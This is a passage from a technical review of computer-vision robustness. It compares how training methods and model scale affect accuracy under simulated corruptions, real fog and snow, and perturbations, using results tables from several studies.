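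| AugMix | 52.3% | 5.5% | 31.5% |
| ANT | 57.7% | 5.6% | 33.3% |
| Stylized ImageNet | 53.7% | 6.5% | 35.1% |

ANT gained 10 points on synthetic corruptions and almost nothing on the natural sets. Training on Stylized ImageNet, which gives photographs the textures of paintings, was the only method that improved all three, but its gains on the natural sets were small.

These results are evidence against treating a corruption score as a measure of general robustness. They are weaker evidence about weather, because neither natural dataset isolates it. A method that doesn't help with drawings of dogs could still help with photographs of dogs in snow.

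### Several corruption sets and real bad weather

In *Suppress and Diversify*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) tested one training method on both new corruptions and real weather. Early in training, the method finds the filters near the input whose output changes least when an image is corrupted. It keeps these filters, adds flipped or transposed copies, and then continues with normal training.

They compared 11 classifiers with and without the method on four sets of corrupted ImageNet images. The average gains below, in points of mean corruption error, come from their published results:

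| Test set | What is new | Average gain | Classifiers that improved |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-C | | 3.7 | 11 of 11 |
| ImageNetV2-C | Photographs | 3.0 | 11 of 11 |
| ImageNet-3DCC | Corruptions, many using depth | 1.7 | 11 of 11 |
| ImageNet-C̄ | Corruptions unlike ImageNet-C | 1.1 | 7 of 11 |

Most of the gain carries over to new photographs with the same corruptions, but much less carries over to new corruptions. The AugMix network's error fell from 72.8 to 68.1 on ImageNet-C but rose from 74.8 to 75.4 on ImageNet-C̄. This suggests that, for a four-part score, a second simulation of haze or snow would be more informative than another collection of photographs with the same simulation.

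Yang and colleagues also tested segmentation models on street scenes. Cityscapes-C contains simulated corruptions, while ACDC contains real photographs taken in fog, rain and snow and at night. The table shows how much the method changed each model's score, in points of the overlap between predicted and true regions:

| Model | Cityscapes-C | Real fog | Real snow | All four real conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
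| DeepLabV3+ | +3.0 | +0.8 | +1.8 | +0.1 |
| PSPNet | +3.5 | +0.8 | +2.9 | +1.6 |
| Mask2Former | +6.3 | +1.0 | +1.4 | −0.2 |
| CCNet | +4.0 | +2.2 | −2.9 | −0.3 |
| DANet | +4.0 | 0.0 | −2.4 | +0.1 |
| GCNet | +3.5 | +3.8 | +5.9 | +3.8 |

Every model improved by at least 3 points on the simulated corruptions, but the average gain in real conditions was below 1 point. Mask2Former gained the most on the simulated corruptions but declined slightly overall in real conditions. Yang and colleagues describe the method as improving most models on ACDC. Four of the six did improve, but two of them by only 0.1 points.

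The correlation of 0.867 that Agnihotri and colleagues found between results on simulated and real snow is consistent with this, because they compared different models, whose general quality affects both results. Yang and colleagues compared each model with an altered version of itself, which is closer to what developers do when they try to lower a score. A simulated test may be good enough for choosing between very different models but unreliable for judging a small improvement to one.

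### Larger models and more training data

Large modern models may depend less on particular augmentations because their training images are more varied. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) tested 36 models trained on 1.2 million to 22 billion images. They used random colour changes, two kinds of geometric masks, added objects, ImageNet-C and ImageNet-R, among other tests. They describe all of these tests as attacks, but none uses the classifier's gradients, and most are corruptions in the sense used here.

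They measured the attack success rate, the share of correctly classified images that a change turns into errors. On average, it fell by 3.2 percentage points for every tenfold increase in training data. But models with more data also tended to be larger. A formula with both factors separates them:

$$\text{success rate} = 137.67 - 0.46\,\log_{10}(\text{images}) - 12.53\,\log_{10}(\text{parameters})$$

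With model size held constant, ten times as much training data is associated with a success rate only 0.46 points lower, compared with 12.5 points for ten times as many parameters. These are correlations among existing models, which also differ in design and data quality. The best model, DINOv2-G, had a success rate of 10.3% after training on 142 million carefully selected images. Two SigLIP models came close to that rate after training on about 155 times as many images.

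Zimmerli and colleagues also fine-tuned ResNet-50 on images with geometric masks. The networks became robust to masks with new shapes, sizes and angles, but not new colours. Robustness to one version of a perturbation therefore doesn't always extend to other versions. When testing with haze and snow, a tester should vary properties such as tint and flake size as well as strength.

The study included no gradient attacks, so it provides little evidence about the adversarial part of a score. The pretraining results of Tang and colleagues show that extra training data can improve one part of a score while worsening another.

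### Predicting accuracy from a model's features

*Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations* (2026) describes a way to estimate accuracy under perturbation on unlabeled images. A foundation model such as CLIP or DINO v2 turns each image into an embedding, a list of numbers that a classifier then uses. The method makes several versions of an image at different perturbation strengths and finds the smallest ball that contains all their embeddings. The ball's radius ranges from 0, when the embeddings are identical, to 1.

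Accuracy fell roughly in a straight line as the radius grew. A linear model fitted on half of a data set predicted accuracy on the other half with small errors. The table shows average accuracy on ImageNet for two of the six foundation models, each combined with a classifier:

| Images | CLIP ViT-L/14 | DINO v2 ViT-g/14 |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 68.4% | 86.6% |
| Gaussian noise | 66.0% | 85.7% |
| Fog | 66.0% | 86.1% |
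| Frost | 61.4% | 83.6% |
| Defocus blur | 60.1% | 82.2% |
| Glass blur | 59.0% | 82.9% |

The radius does not perfectly rank perturbations by how much they reduce accuracy. For this CLIP model, it was largest under defocus blur, but glass blur reduced accuracy more. Like other measures of stability, the radius also does not use the correct label.

Here too, robustness to one perturbation did not reliably predict robustness to another. DINO v2's ViT-L/14 had more stable embeddings than CLIP's model of the same size under fog and Gaussian noise, but less stable ones under frost and defocus blur. Larger DINO v2 models were more stable, while larger CLIP models were generally less stable, so the benefit of size that Zimmerli and colleagues found does not hold for every model family and measure.

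The radius could help monitor a camera system after installation, when new images have no labels. An engineer would still need labelled images to fit the line relating radius to accuracy, and a simulation of each perturbation to compute the radius. The study tested neither snow nor adversarial perturbations, so the engineer would have to measure those two parts of the four-part score directly.
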